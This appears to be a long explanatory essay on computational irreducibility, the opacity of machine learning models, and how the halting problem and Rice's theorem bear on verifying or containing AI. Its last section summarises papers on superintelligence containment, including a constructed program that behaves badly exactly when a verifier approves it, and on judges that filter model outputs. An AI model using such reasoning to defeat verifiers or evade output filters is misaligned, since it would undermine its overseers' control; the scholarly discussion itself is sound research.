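# Computational irreducibility and the practical opacity of machine learning models

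## What computational irreducibility and opacity mean

A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find its later states with substantially less work than running the process itself. Wolfram (1985) argued in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* that such processes are common in nature, even among systems with very simple rules. In the philosophy of science, a process is epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all of its elements that matter for knowledge. Humphreys (2009) defined the term in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* with computer simulations in mind, and other philosophers have since applied it to machine learning.

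Machine learning models can seem both computationally irreducible and opaque, because they run on general-purpose computers and their developers often cannot say why a model gave a particular output. Several ideas that are easy to confuse bear on whether the first fact explains the second, and whether either makes the models impossible to predict or understand in practice.

### Stored programs and universal machines

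*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) describes a digital computer as having three parts: a store, an executive unit that performs single operations, and a control that makes sure the machine carries out its instructions in the right order. The instructions are kept in the store with the data and written in the same symbols, an arrangement called a stored program. In Turing's example, the digits 6809430217 mean "add the number at position 6809 to the number at position 4302 and put the result back in 4302", with the final 17 standing for addition. The instruction takes up ten digits, the same as a stored number. To give the machine a new job, an operator only has to put new digits in the store.

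A computer of this kind is a universal machine, meaning it can carry out any computation if it has enough storage and receives a suitable program as data. Turing thought such machines were fairly well suited to prediction because they jump between clearly separate states, so a small error in someone's knowledge of the state does not grow. In the physical world, by contrast, moving one electron slightly might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. Anyone who has the full table of a machine's states and transitions can work out what it will do. But Turing planned to do this by having a second computer work through the table. This means running the process again, so it gives the answer early only if the second computer is faster.

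### Rule 30 by hand

Cellular automata make the difficulty visible on squared paper. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each black (1) or white (0). At every step each cell takes a new colour that depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can show eight patterns, and a rule has to assign a new colour to each of the eight, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Wolfram introduced them in 1983. The number of a rule is its list of eight new colours, read as a binary number. For rule 30 the list is 00011110, as MathWorld's *Rule 30* sets out:

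| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New centre cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The same table can be written as a formula. If p, q and r are the left, centre and right cells, the new cell is the remainder when p + q + r + qr is divided by 2. Wolfram Research's *Elementary Cellular Automata* lists the rule in this form.

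The first row is endless and white except for one black cell. The white cell to its left has the pattern 001 around it and turns black. The black cell has the pattern 010 and stays black, and the white cell to its right has 100 and turns black. The next row is therefore 111. Its patterns, from left to right, are 001, 011, 111, 110 and 100, which give 11001. The patterns in that row are 001, 011, 110, 100, 001, 010 and 100, which give 1101111.

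```
row 0    0 0 0 1 0 0 0
row 1    0 0 1 1 1 0 0
row 2    0 1 1 0 0 1 0
row 3    1 1 0 1 1 1 1
```

Rule 254, by comparison, turns a cell black whenever any of the three cells is black. From the same start, the black block gains one cell at each end per step, so row n has 2n + 1 black cells. We can therefore describe row one million without drawing any rows. A method like this, which gives a later state with much less work than running every step, is a shortcut. For rule 30, the number of black cells goes 1, 3, 3, 6, 4, 9, 5, 12, and no comparable formula is apparent. The column under the first black cell begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram followed that column for a million steps and found no repetition and no meaningful departure from randomness in any test he tried. Rule 30's overall pattern has some order, such as diagonal bands on the left side,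 but far less than one would expect from such a short rule.

### Wolfram's claim

Wolfram wrote in 1985 that theoretical physics had mostly looked for shortcuts, such as a formula that gives a planet's position in a thousand years without tracing the years between. He argued that a shortcut works only when the person predicting can use a more powerful kind of computation than the system itself performs. Some cellular automata can act as universal machines, with the starting row as the program, and nobody has a more powerful kind of computation with which to predict them. Wolfram later explained that a universal system can imitate any other system, including any device built to predict it faster than it runs, so a device that always succeeded would have to run faster than itself.

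A shortcut can save a lot of computation. Suppose we want to know the colour of a cell after a million steps. The number one million has seven digits, and the best kind of shortcut would give the answer in about the time it takes to read them. Without a shortcut, we have to run all million steps, and each extra digit in the step count multiplies the work by ten.

The argument about outrunning covers only universal systems and predictors that must succeed in every case. In 1985 Wolfram proposed the broader thesis that irreducible systems are common, largely on the evidence that nobody knew shortcuts for many of the systems that scientists study. He was careful about single examples, and called the last four of the seven automaton patterns he printed "probably" irreducible. He also allowed that particular cases might have simple criteria and that some questions about irreducible systems might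 still be answerable with little computation.

Wolfram's book goes further and proposes a Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that almost any system whose behaviour is not obviously simple performs computations as sophisticated as any other. He infers that practically everything beyond repetitive or nested patterns is irreducible, so knowing a system's rules and exact starting state is not enough to predict it with little computation. The principle is a conjecture about the world, and the claim that irreducibility is this widespread depends on it. How much computation rule 30's central column requires was still an open question in 2019, when Wolfram offered $10,000 for an answer.

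### How a network produces text

A neural network does arithmetic in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function and passes on one number. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) gives the example of a network that recognizes handwritten digits. The first layer takes in pixel values, the hidden layers extract features, and the last layer gives the digit. One run from input to output, called a forward pass, always goes through the same number of layers, so the amount of work is known beforehand. A language model is a network that outputs a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next in a text. A program around the network picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. A reply of 500 tokens takes 500 passes in sequence,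 because each pass depends on the tokens before it. This loop can continue for as long as its operators let it, much as rule 30 can be grown row by row.

Developers choose a model's architecture, learning algorithm and data, as Zednik (2019) points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem*. Training then sets the weights, which no programmer chooses, by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the error on examples. This procedure is clear, and *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) observes that students in a first class often have to program it themselves. The opacity is in the result, a very large collection of numbers that work together, with no accompanying explanation of how.

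### Humphreys's two definitions

Humphreys defines opacity relative to a knower X and a time t. A process is epistemically opaque to X at t if X does not know, at t, all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X if the nature of X makes it impossible for X to know them all. Humphreys used only the weaker notion in his 2004 book and added the stronger one in 2009.

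Humphreys leaves what counts as a relevant element to be decided case by case. In his example of a mathematical proof, one reader needs a certain step to be convinced, while another finds it too trivial to mention. Zednik supplies a criterion, under which an element is relevant if the person can cite it to explain another element or the final output. On both accounts, opacity is a relation between a process and a person, so the same model can be more opaque to a customer than to an engineer.

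Zednik reads "impossible" in a practical sense. What a person can know depends on time, money and computing power, so better tools of analysis make fewer things impossible to know. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, agrees that opacity is essential only so far as the knower cannot realistically overcome real-world limits, though he also counts the universality of computers among its sources. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) distinguishes systems that are opaque in practice, because they have too many weights for anyone to go through, from systems that no human may be in a position to understand even in principle. Humphreys's text supports the practical reading, since he complains about philosophers who imagine computers that finish in no time and notes that a weather model is useless for prediction if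 it runs too slowly.

Two narrower terms describe limits in practice rather than in principle. *Practical opacity* means that people with realistic time and tools cannot say why a model does what it does. *Practical unpredictability* means that they cannot say in advance what it will do.

Humphreys ties opacity to the lack of shortcuts. He writes that if mathematicians found new functions that solved a model scientists can now only simulate, the path from model to application would no longer be opaque. But he also borrows an example from the physicist Steven Weinberg, which suggests that having every step of a computation is not enough to see what matters in it. If a computer followed every molecule in a glass of water, it would produce a huge amount of tape recording every step, but its users would still have to find out where on the tape to look for turbulence or temperature.

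### Five things a person may want to know

"Predicting" and "understanding" a model can each mean several things. At least five are worth keeping apart.

1. **The output for one input.** Anyone who has the weights can get this by running the model. In this mathematical sense, *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) remarks, deep networks are fully transparent.
2. **That output before running the model**, or at any rate for much less work than a run costs. Irreducibility, if a model has it, rules out exactly this.
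3. **The model's behaviour over all inputs**, for example whether any prompt whatever would make it reveal a password. Trying them all is hopeless. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ different prompts of 100 tokens.
4. **The reason for an output.** Here it matters who is asking. In Zednik's example of a system that scores loan applications, an engineer needs to find the internal variables to change when the scores go wrong. A rejected applicant presumably wants to know what part her income played, and a printout of the weights would not help her.
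5. **What the internal parts represent.** Greif takes from the philosopher Florian Boge a distinction between not seeing how a model operates and not seeing what it represents, and holds that a person can lack either kind of insight without lacking the other. Humphreys came to speak of the "representational opacity" of deep networks, and *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) quotes a question from his 2017 paper with Rafael Alvarado, whether some opaque representations are "permanently unknowable".

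A further question is how training arrived at these weights rather than others. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) treats this as a separate kind of opacity.

### Turing's program and Turing's teacher

An example in Turing's paper shows that a program's replies can be hard to predict even when someone understands how it works. Turing was answering people who doubted that fixed laws govern human behaviour because nobody had found such laws. He described a program he had put on the Manchester computer, which used only 1,000 units of storage and answered a sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the reply to an untried number. (Collecting all the replies, at two seconds each, would take more than 600 million years.) Yet Turing had written the program, and could presumably have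 explained any reply by going through the instructions.

The challenge is for an observer who sees only the replies. Someone with the instructions could work out the next reply by following them, so the passage does not show that the program was irreducible. Turing had the instructions, but that does not mean he already knew the replies. Elsewhere in the paper he says machines often surprise him, and he calls it a fallacy to assume that a mind that learns a fact immediately knows all its consequences.

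The other passage describes the reverse situation. Turing proposes to build a simple "child" machine and educate it, partly by rewards and punishments. He expects its teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" but still able, to some extent, to predict what the pupil will do. He contrasts this with ordinary computing, where the aim is to have a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. Turing had little experimental evidence for this forecast. He had taught one such machine a few things, but he did not consider his method really successful. Still, the situation he describes is logically possible, and a developer who has trained a network and watched it for a month is in much the same position as the teacher.

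### The argument from irreducibility to opacity

Together these ideas suggest an argument that trained models must stay beyond us:

1. Machine learning models are general computations.
2. General computations are often irreducible.
3. Nobody can predict what is irreducible.
4. Nobody can understand what nobody can predict.

If all four hold, then machine learning models are often impossible to predict and impossible to understand.

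Different kinds of evidence are relevant to each premise. Whether models are general computations depends largely on whether "general" describes the computer, the design of the network, or one particular set of trained weights. Clarifying this requires conceptual analysis, helped by theorems on what networks of a given design can compute.

The claim is that processes are often computationally irreducible. Theorems can establish that certain problems have no shortcut, but whether the processes people encounter lack one is also an empirical question. Cellular automata are the natural place to look for an answer because their rules are fully known and they take little compute to run.

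Premise 3 is about prediction, so researchers can test it by trying to make predictions. They can look for large-scale features of an automaton that they can forecast even when they can't forecast its individual cells, and they can measure how well people or other programs predict what a deployed model will do.

Turing's program and Turing's teacher are conceptual cases that bear on the step from prediction to understanding. For real networks, the evidence comes from theorems on how much computation it takes to explain an output, and from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour from its weights and internal activity.

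## The argument from the generality of digital computers

The argument from irreducibility begins with the fact that models are general computations. Greif thinks this generality makes computer models opaque for a reason unrelated to shortcuts. He holds that we cannot determine what a model's parts stand for by inspecting them.

Greif separates two sources of opacity. The first is complexity, when a model has too many parts interacting in too many ways for anyone to follow. Better techniques can help with this by simplifying or summarizing the model, as researchers in explainable AI try to do. The second is the universality of computers, which he thinks causes opacity even if every part of a model is simple and someone knows exactly how each part works.

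### From scientific models to computer models

Greif starts with the models that scientists built before they had computers. Such a model gives people access to something they cannot easily observe or manipulate, because some of its elements correspond to elements of the thing modelled. In an orrery, a clockwork model of the solar system, each ball stands for a planet, and the gears turn the balls at speeds in the same ratios as the planets' own. The builder chose the balls and gears to represent the planets and their motions. Users have to know which ball stands for which planet, but they can ignore what alloy the gears are made of. Greif accepts that scientific models are always opaque in some irrelevant respects like this.

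Computers are different, because a universal machine can serve as a model of any other machine, as Turing put it in a 1946 letter that Greif quotes. Greif's argument from there has four steps:

1. The same few operations can model any phenomenon that is open to computation at all.
2. Nobody chose those operations for their likeness to a particular phenomenon, so there is no reason to expect a likeness.
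3. To understand a model, a person has to grasp how its elements relate to the phenomenon.
4. So a person can know everything about the elementary operations and still not understand the model.

On this view, people have to establish the relation at a higher level by interpreting the output, for instance as a map or a chart.

Greif compares the elements of older models to brush strokes and those of computer models to letters of the alphabet. A single stroke can depict a branch, so it has some meaning by itself, while a letter has none. Meaning starts with words and sentences. Only someone who understands those can work out what a particular letter contributes, and someone who knew only the alphabet could infer very little about the language.

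### One byte, four readings

A byte is eight binary digits. The table shows four ways to read the byte 01000001, and what each reading becomes when a computer adds one to the byte.

| Read as | 01000001 | 01000010 |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 65 | 66 |
| Letter (ASCII code) | A | B |
| Instruction (Intel 8080 processor) | copy register C into register B | copy register D into register B |
| Pixel (0 is black, 255 is white) | dark grey | a very slightly lighter grey |

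The adding circuit performs the same operation whether we interpret the result as counting, moving along the alphabet, altering a program or brightening a picture. The byte could also stand for rule 65 in Wolfram's numbering of cellular automata. Greif calls this kind of underdetermination "Turing universality", meaning that elements of one type can make up many different higher-level operations.

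He also uses the converse, "multiple realisability", where different sets of elements can perform the same higher-level operation. To double 65, a program can add 65 to itself, look up the answer in a table, or shift every binary digit one place to the left, which gives 10000010, or 130. Someone who knows only that the program doubles numbers cannot tell which method it uses. If the eight digits instead represent a row of black and white pixels, the same shift moves the picture one pixel to the left.

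Neural networks also have many equivalent versions. Søgaard (2024) notes in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* that a layer of n neurons can be arranged in n! equivalent ways, which is more than 3.5 million for n = 10.

Multiple realisability prevents people from inferring the mechanism from the function, but this is not much of an obstacle for someone who has the model, because she can read the program and see that it shifts digits. She may still not know whether the program is doing arithmetic or handling a picture. Greif's claim about the limits of inspection therefore depends mainly on Turing universality.

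### Greif's exceptions and his conclusion

Greif allows an exception where the phenomenon is itself computational, or where its key elements share important properties with computational processes. His example is predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects its errors. Researchers who hold this theory use networks closely related to ordinary deep networks but designed for biological realism. They expect the network's architecture, though not its elementary operations, to correspond to processing in the cortex.

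Engineers who build deep networks for classification usually have no such aim. Greif regards these networks as the case that combines complexity and universality, because they are extremely complex and their designers deliberately do without plausible analogies to the brain.

He concludes that opacity from complexity might be resolvable in principle, though perhaps not in ways that people could reach or use. Where opacity comes from universality, people may sometimes be able to establish an analogy that makes a model more transparent, but in other cases such an analogy will remain "stubbornly elusive". He offers no test for deciding which case applies to a given network.

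### What the argument can establish

Greif's argument is about what a model represents, not whether anyone can predict its output, so it is independent of irreducibility. Suppose a programmer uses rule 254 to model a fire spreading along a line of trees. The shortcut for that rule lets anyone predict the fire, but the digits in memory would be the same if the programmer were modelling a rumour passing along a line of people. If a computer runs rule 30 simply to study rule 30, each digit plainly represents one cell, but nobody knows a shortcut for predicting the output.

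The argument also applies to all digital computers, so it cannot explain what is special about neural networks. A payroll program runs on the same universal machine and uses the same elementary operations, yet its programmers can say which variable holds an employee's salary, because they named it. No one assigned meanings to a network's internal variables. Training may still produce variables that track things in the world, and these would supply the relation that Greif finds missing.

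Greif could reply that the programmers' names are just the kind of external resource he has in mind. That seems right, but people also have many external resources for understanding a network. With the digit-recognizing network, for example, they know the position of every input pixel and the meaning of all ten outputs. An engineer can also change the input and watch which internal numbers change. She is more like someone who has a large library in the language and a native speaker to question than someone who has only an alphabet.

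The argument's weak point is its move from single elements to the whole model. Greif shows that elementary operations do not determine what a model represents, but it does not follow that the whole network, together with its inputs and outputs, also fails to determine this. A byte on its own can be read in at least four ways, but a byte sent to a text display is a letter. A network with fixed weights also computes one particular function, unlike a computer, which can run any program.

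### Does encoding destroy the description?

Reidpath, of Queen Margaret University, defends a more sweeping version of the claim that inspection fails. He contrasts compact descriptions made for reading with expanded systems made for running. One of his examples is Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a two-dimensional grid in which people can mechanically encode a Turing machine, an abstract model of a computer. Reidpath argues that recovering a usable description from the grid is impossible if the encoding is many-to-many and the meaning lies in a causal process spread across the system instead of in explicit symbols. He thinks large neural networks meet both conditions.

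On his account, the main obstacle, more than the amount of work, is that the system does not contain what is needed to interpret it. Either the encoding lost information that the reverse translation needs, or the running system never contained one privileged description.

The argument rests on the idea of a "causal container", which *What We Call a Cause* (2026), a preprint from the same university, defines as the whole arrangement of conditions that produces an outcome. For example, aspirin reduces a fever only when it is taken by a feverish patient with a working biochemical pathway. Reidpath holds that people can know a process only if they can draw a boundary around the relevant arrangement. In a system made for running, the causal pathway still exists, but nobody can draw that boundary.

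Reidpath presents this as a philosophical thesis, not a formal result. The argument doesn't show that losing the original description means losing every usable one. Compilers usually discard a programmer's comments and variable names, and nobody can recover those from the machine code. Engineers can still reconstruct readable programs from it, and two quite different reconstructions can both be correct. A trained network had no original description to lose, so Reidpath has to rely on the claim that no privileged description ever existed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from the opposite hypothesis, that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. Networks could differ in this respect, so deciding between these views requires examining them, not just conceptual argument.

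*Mathematical Proof Beyond Symbolic Proof* (2026), another preprint from Queen Margaret University, applies a similar idea to mathematics done by networks. It denies that better tools alone would close the gap between symbolic proofs and a network's internal geometry. But it claims that people cannot close the gap under "feasible verification constraints", which sounds like a practical limit.

### Søgaard's test

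Søgaard looks for the source of opacity in the networks, not in the computers that run them. He calls a network inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how the training data led to its weights. Other writers have blamed one or both kinds on five properties:

- size, meaning the number of parameters;
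- continuity, meaning that the network calculates with continuous values;
- nonlinearity;
- instrumentality, meaning that internal variables have no defined meaning;
- incrementality, meaning that the network learns from small batches of data in a particular order.

Søgaard adds one of these properties to a model that people generally consider transparent and checks whether the model becomes opaque. Removing a property from a network would be less informative, because a network that is opaque for several reasons could stay opaque after one of them is removed. His transparent models are small decision trees, which are nested if-else rules, and small naive Bayes classifiers, which combine the evidence from each feature separately using frequencies in the training data. One of his trees sorts coloured blocks, outputting 1 for red cylinders and blue boxes, and 0 for red boxes and blue cylinders.

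Size makes such models inference-opaque, because nobody can keep track of a million nested conditions. It can do the same to a naive Bayes classifier, even though a person can go through the classifier's weights one at a time. If the classifier judges a film review, "these eight positive words outweigh these four negative ones" is a rough explanation, but a list of eight thousand positive words and four thousand negative ones is not. Size does not make the classifier training-opaque, since each weight still reflects a statistic that is easy to compute from the data.

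The small transparent models already rule out continuity and nonlinearity as causes of opacity. Naive Bayes calculates with continuous probabilities, and the block-sorting tree is nonlinear. Søgaard answers the objection that chains of nonlinear functions are harder to understand than single ones by working through a chain of two. It returns x for inputs up to 15, 4x + 3 for inputs above 15 and up to 30, and 12x + 19 above that, which is tedious but not mysterious. Longer chains are harder to follow, which he attributes to their size.

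Training-opacity comes from incremental training. Even a network with two weights is training-opaque, because thousands or millions of examples may have affected each weight, in an order that nobody recorded. Søgaard makes an exception for algorithms that guarantee the same result whatever the order of the examples, such as ID5R, which builds decision trees.

Instrumentality comes closest to Greif's worry. Søgaard replies that scientists routinely use compound variables. Mass, for example, is volume times density, and a small decision tree with a node for mass is still easy to read. This is less convincing than his other cases because "mass" already has a name and a meaning. Without its labels, the block-sorting tree is just a rule that outputs 1 if a and b are the same and 0 if they differ. Anyone can explain each output from the inputs, so the rule is transparent by Søgaard's definition.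 But we can't tell from the rule whether it is sorting blocks or reporting whether two jurors agree, so even a model with two variables can be opaque in Greif's sense. Søgaard restricts his paper to the internal workings of networks, so the two accounts are compatible.

Søgaard also proposes a "bold empirical hypothesis" that no small model is inference-opaque, but admits he has no proof that size is the only source of inference-opacity. Rule 30 is hard to reconcile with this hypothesis. Its table has eight entries, but explaining the colour of the central cell in row one million may require citing hundreds of billions of earlier cells. Søgaard could count the length of the run as part of the size, as he does with long chains of functions. Size would then mean the amount of computation rather than the number of parameters, and a language model would become more opaque with every token it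 writes.

If size is the problem, the remedy is a smaller approximation of the network, but the more the approximation leaves out, the less faithful it is. Søgaard compares this to summarizing *The Lord of the Rings* on one page and then on half a page. Some methods remove 95% of a network's parameters with little loss of performance, but a network with a million parameters would still have 50,000 left.

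### Other accounts of the sources

The philosopher Claus Beisbart, as Greif reports, treats opacity as a matter of degree, so that a process is more opaque the harder it is for people to know and understand why its results arise. Søgaard's findings about size fit this view well. Boge, whose distinction between operation and representation Greif borrows, thinks opacity about what a model has learned is peculiar to deep learning. Søgaard disagrees, because other learning algorithms are also large, instrumental and incremental. But if Boge is even roughly right that the learning process is responsible, universality is not enough to explain the problem, since a weather simulation also runs on a universal machine and its programmers know which variable is the temperature.

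Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems*, list eight sources in three groups and suggest remedies for each.

| Group | Source | Possible remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Architectural | Complexity | Simplify the system, or pick out the relevant information |
| Architectural | Representations foreign to humans | Match them to human concepts, or coin new concepts |
| Analytical | Missing skills and background knowledge | Education, or explanations suited to the audience |
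| Analytical | Missing tools | Develop the tools |
| Analytical | Lacking resources | More time, money or computing power, or a cheaper model |
| Socio-technical | Dependence on other experts | Collaboration, trustworthy institutions |
| Socio-technical | Lost knowledge | Reverse engineering, better documentation |
| Socio-technical | Intentional concealment | Laws, open-source software, whistle-blowing |

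Universality is not on the list. The closest thing to Greif's problem is "link opacity", where people are unsure which parts of a model represent which parts of the world. Mann and colleagues treat it as a result of complexity and foreign representation together, not as a separate type. The unlabelled block-sorting rule suggests that this is not quite right, since it is neither complex nor foreign. They could classify this case under missing background knowledge, though, and a short note from the rule's author would solve the problem. *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems* (Facchini and Termine, 2022) does treat link opacity as a separate type, alongside access opacity and semantic opacity.

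Irreducibility would belong under lack of resources. Mann and colleagues recommend increasing the resources or reducing the need for them, but note that supplying enough may be impossible for computationally intractable problems.

### Opaque to whom?

Several of these sources depend on who is trying to understand the system. Old banking software written in COBOL, a programming language from the 1950s, becomes more opaque as the programmers who know the language retire, even if the code stays the same.

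Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, defines opacity relative to the responsible person. A process is opaque when that person cannot survey the steps from input to output in time to use them. By this standard, a "glassbox" AI, whose internal processes people can fully see and interpret, is a distant ideal. Neither users nor engineers can survey a language model's steps as it produces an answer, and Schliesser doubts that they can always do so afterwards. A reader objected that he did not understand his refrigerator either. Schliesser answered that the responsible agent is the one who matters, and another reader proposed asking whether the relevant experts can reconstruct the causes of a failure, as they usually can for a refrigerator or a mountain bike.

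Schliesser worries particularly about failures. After a plane crash, investigators work backwards from the flight recorders and the wreckage, and he sees no equivalent of a flight recorder for language models. This is too pessimistic in one respect, because an operator can store the prompt, the weights and every token, and Søgaard points out that all the calculations in a network are explicit and could in theory be printed out. Investigators would then have a more complete record than any flight recorder provides, but, as with Weinberg's tape, they would still have to find the steps that matter.

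A system that is opaque in this way can still be useful. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, recalls that physicists used some Monte Carlo simulations, which rely on random sampling, even though the simulations were inscrutable in practice. People also rely on human experts, though nobody can print out their reasoning. Søgaard imagines a doctor, Mary, who happens to have seen sleep apnoea only in patients with bushy eyebrows. She may now diagnose it partly from eyebrows without knowing that she does, and the experiences that gave her the habit probably cannot be recovered. He concludes that networks are less opaque than people in practice. If opacity means lack of access to the steps, he has a good case. But as one of Schliesser's readers remarked, people have far more background familiarity with other people than with AI, which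 helps them guess where a doctor is likely to make mistakes.

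## Theorems on what no general procedure can decide about programs

Because a universal machine takes programs as data, one program can examine another. It would be useful to have a program that could examine any other and report whether that program will ever stop, leak a password or injure someone. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. In the early 1950s Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost every question about what programs compute. Several papers have since applied these theorems to AI, and some conclude that nobody can predict or control advanced systems.

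### The halting problem

A program halts on an input if it eventually stops. We can run the program to see whether it halts, but if it is still running after a week, it may stop a minute later or never. For example, a few lines of code can check the even numbers from 4 up and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. To know whether this program halts, we would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742.

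The halting problem is to find one procedure that takes any program and any input and, after a finite time, correctly answers "halts" or "runs forever". Turing's proof that there is no such procedure goes as follows in modern terms:

1. Suppose someone has the procedure and calls it H. Given the text of a program p and an input x, H(p, x) always returns the right answer.
2. Using H as a component, write a program D. It takes the text of a program p, asks H what p does when its input is its own text, and then does the opposite.

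```
D(p):
    if H(p, p) = "halts":
        loop forever
    else:
        stop
```

3. D is also a program, so it has a text. Run D on that text.
4. If H answers "halts", D loops forever. If H answers "runs forever", D stops. H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

For any candidate procedure, this gives a specific case that the candidate gets wrong or never answers. The case may be easy to decide by other means. For example, if the candidate answers "runs forever" about D, then D stops, and anyone who runs D can see this. A programmer could add D to the candidate as a special case, but the improved candidate would fail on a new D.

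The proof uses the idea of a stored program whenever it treats a program's text as data. H reads p as data, D passes H the same text both as a program and as that program's input, and in step 3 D receives its own text. A stored-program computer allows all of this, but the proof doesn't require instructions and data to share a memory. It would also work for a computer whose instructions are wired into a panel, as long as people can write its programs in symbols it accepts as input.

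### Rice's theorem

By Rice's theorem, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of what it computes, such as printing a password on some input. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as being longer than 100 lines, which are easy to check.

Take the password example, and let G be a program that prints the password whatever its input. For any program T and input x, we can write a new program N:

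```
N(y):
    run T on x and discard the result
    run G on y
```

If T halts on x, N then does exactly what G does. If T never halts on x, N never reaches its second line and prints nothing. N therefore prints the password if and only if T halts on x. If a procedure could determine whether any given program prints the password, applying it to N would solve the halting problem for every T and x, which is impossible.

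For any other property, we need a program G that has it, and programs that never output anything must lack it. If such programs have the property, as with "never prints the password", we can use the opposite property, because a procedure that decides one also decides the other. Programs again serve as data, since we build the text of N around the text of T and give it to the procedure to examine, without having to run N.

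The theorem does not rule out a checker that sometimes answers "don't know". If the checker's users reject every program that it cannot prove safe, they never accept a dangerous one, but they also reject some safe ones.

### Containing a superintelligence

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, use the same construction with harm in place of the password. They imagine a control program that lets a program R run on an input D if and only if this will not harm humans, which requires a procedure, Harm(R, D), to predict harm. To show that this procedure cannot exist, they describe a program that runs another program, T, on T's input in isolation, where it cannot hurt anyone, and then carries out a harmful action. This program harms people if and only if T halts.

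To apply this theorem about all programs to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the superintelligence can simulate a universal machine, that its input, the state of the world, can include any program and data, and that it can perform at least one harmful action. They conclude that no single algorithm solves every instance of the containment problem. They also infer from Rice's theorem that we may not be able to tell when a superintelligent machine has arrived.

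The Max Planck Society announced the paper under the title *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, which is stronger than the proof supports. Alfonseca and colleagues allow for approximate solutions with an arbitrarily small error rate, and they point out that people use smartphones every day without any proof that opening an app will not start a nuclear war. They doubt that such practical confidence would carry over to a superintelligence, but they accept that computability theory cannot settle the matter. Their result also depends on the words "if and only if". A control program that blocked every doubtful case could keep people safe, though it would also block some harmless and useful actions.

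### Arbitrary programs and particular programs

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, observes that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. In the same way, engineers can prove things about particular programs. For example, a program that subtracts 1 from a whole number until it reaches 0 halts on infinitely many inputs, and one sentence is enough to prove it.

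Whether a single program halts on a single input is always decidable, because one of two trivial procedures, "always answer 'halts'" and "always answer 'runs forever'", must be correct, even if we don't know which. This is true of the Goldbach program too, although whether it halts may be unknown. Undecidability in the sense of the theorem requires an infinite family of cases.

But one program can generate an infinite family of cases if its inputs are unlimited. Suppose R runs any program it is given as input and does something harmful once that program finishes. R is short and completely known, but no procedure can decide for every input whether R will cause harm. Alfonseca and colleagues' assumption puts a superintelligence in the same position, so pointing out that engineers deal with particular programs does not answer their argument.

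CSER replies, more convincingly, that engineers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines. Alfonseca and colleagues had argued that such restrictions are acceptable for train scheduling, where engineers already use formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification), but not for a machine meant to deal with epidemics or poverty. CSER answers that the problems people care about are not arbitrary either. This is reasonable, although an AI agent that writes and runs its own code comes fairly close to executing arbitrary subroutines, as the original argument assumed.

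One of CSER's examples suggests how to deal with such an agent. Researchers have proved that an operating system was correctly implemented, and operating systems have to run whatever programs their users install. No procedure can decide which of those programs will halt, but an operating system can interrupt them with a timer, and it can deny them access to files without predicting what they would do with them. Engineers can therefore guarantee some things about a system that runs arbitrary programs.

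Such guarantees are limited by the quality of the specification. Engineers can define precisely which files a program may open, but nobody has defined harming a human as precisely. CSER also accepts that programs predictable in principle may be too complex to predict in practice, and regards their unintended consequences as a great potential source of risk.

### Machines built to halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, set aside the specification problem by assuming that someone has already written a judge, a program that takes an input and a model's output and approves or rejects the output. A model is aligned if the judge approves its output for every input. If the judge approves some outputs and rejects others, Rice's theorem implies that no verifier can decide, for every program, whether it is aligned.

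Melo and colleagues also describe a program that any proposed verifier would misjudge. The program copies its own code from memory and runs the verifier on it. If the verifier approves the code, the program produces a bad output, and otherwise it behaves well. The program can read its own code because its instructions are stored in the same memory as its data.

Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should build AI systems from parts with proven properties instead of trying to verify arbitrary models afterwards. An ordinary network has a fixed number of layers, so a forward pass always halts. If the input is L bits long, a verifier can run all 2ᴸ inputs and have a judge assess each output for alignment. This makes alignment decidable, though they call the method intractable.

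Their more practical proposal is to filter the network's outputs. The system runs the network on the input it has received, passes the output to the judge, and returns a harmless dummy output if the judge rejects it. For example, a simple filter can replace any number below 0 with 0 and any number above 1 with 1, so that the output is always a possible probability, whatever the network's weights. A filter handles one output at a time, so nobody has to check all the inputs beforehand. Melo and colleagues admit that the hard part is writing the judge. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) also cites proofs of computational barriers to filtering inputs and outputs.

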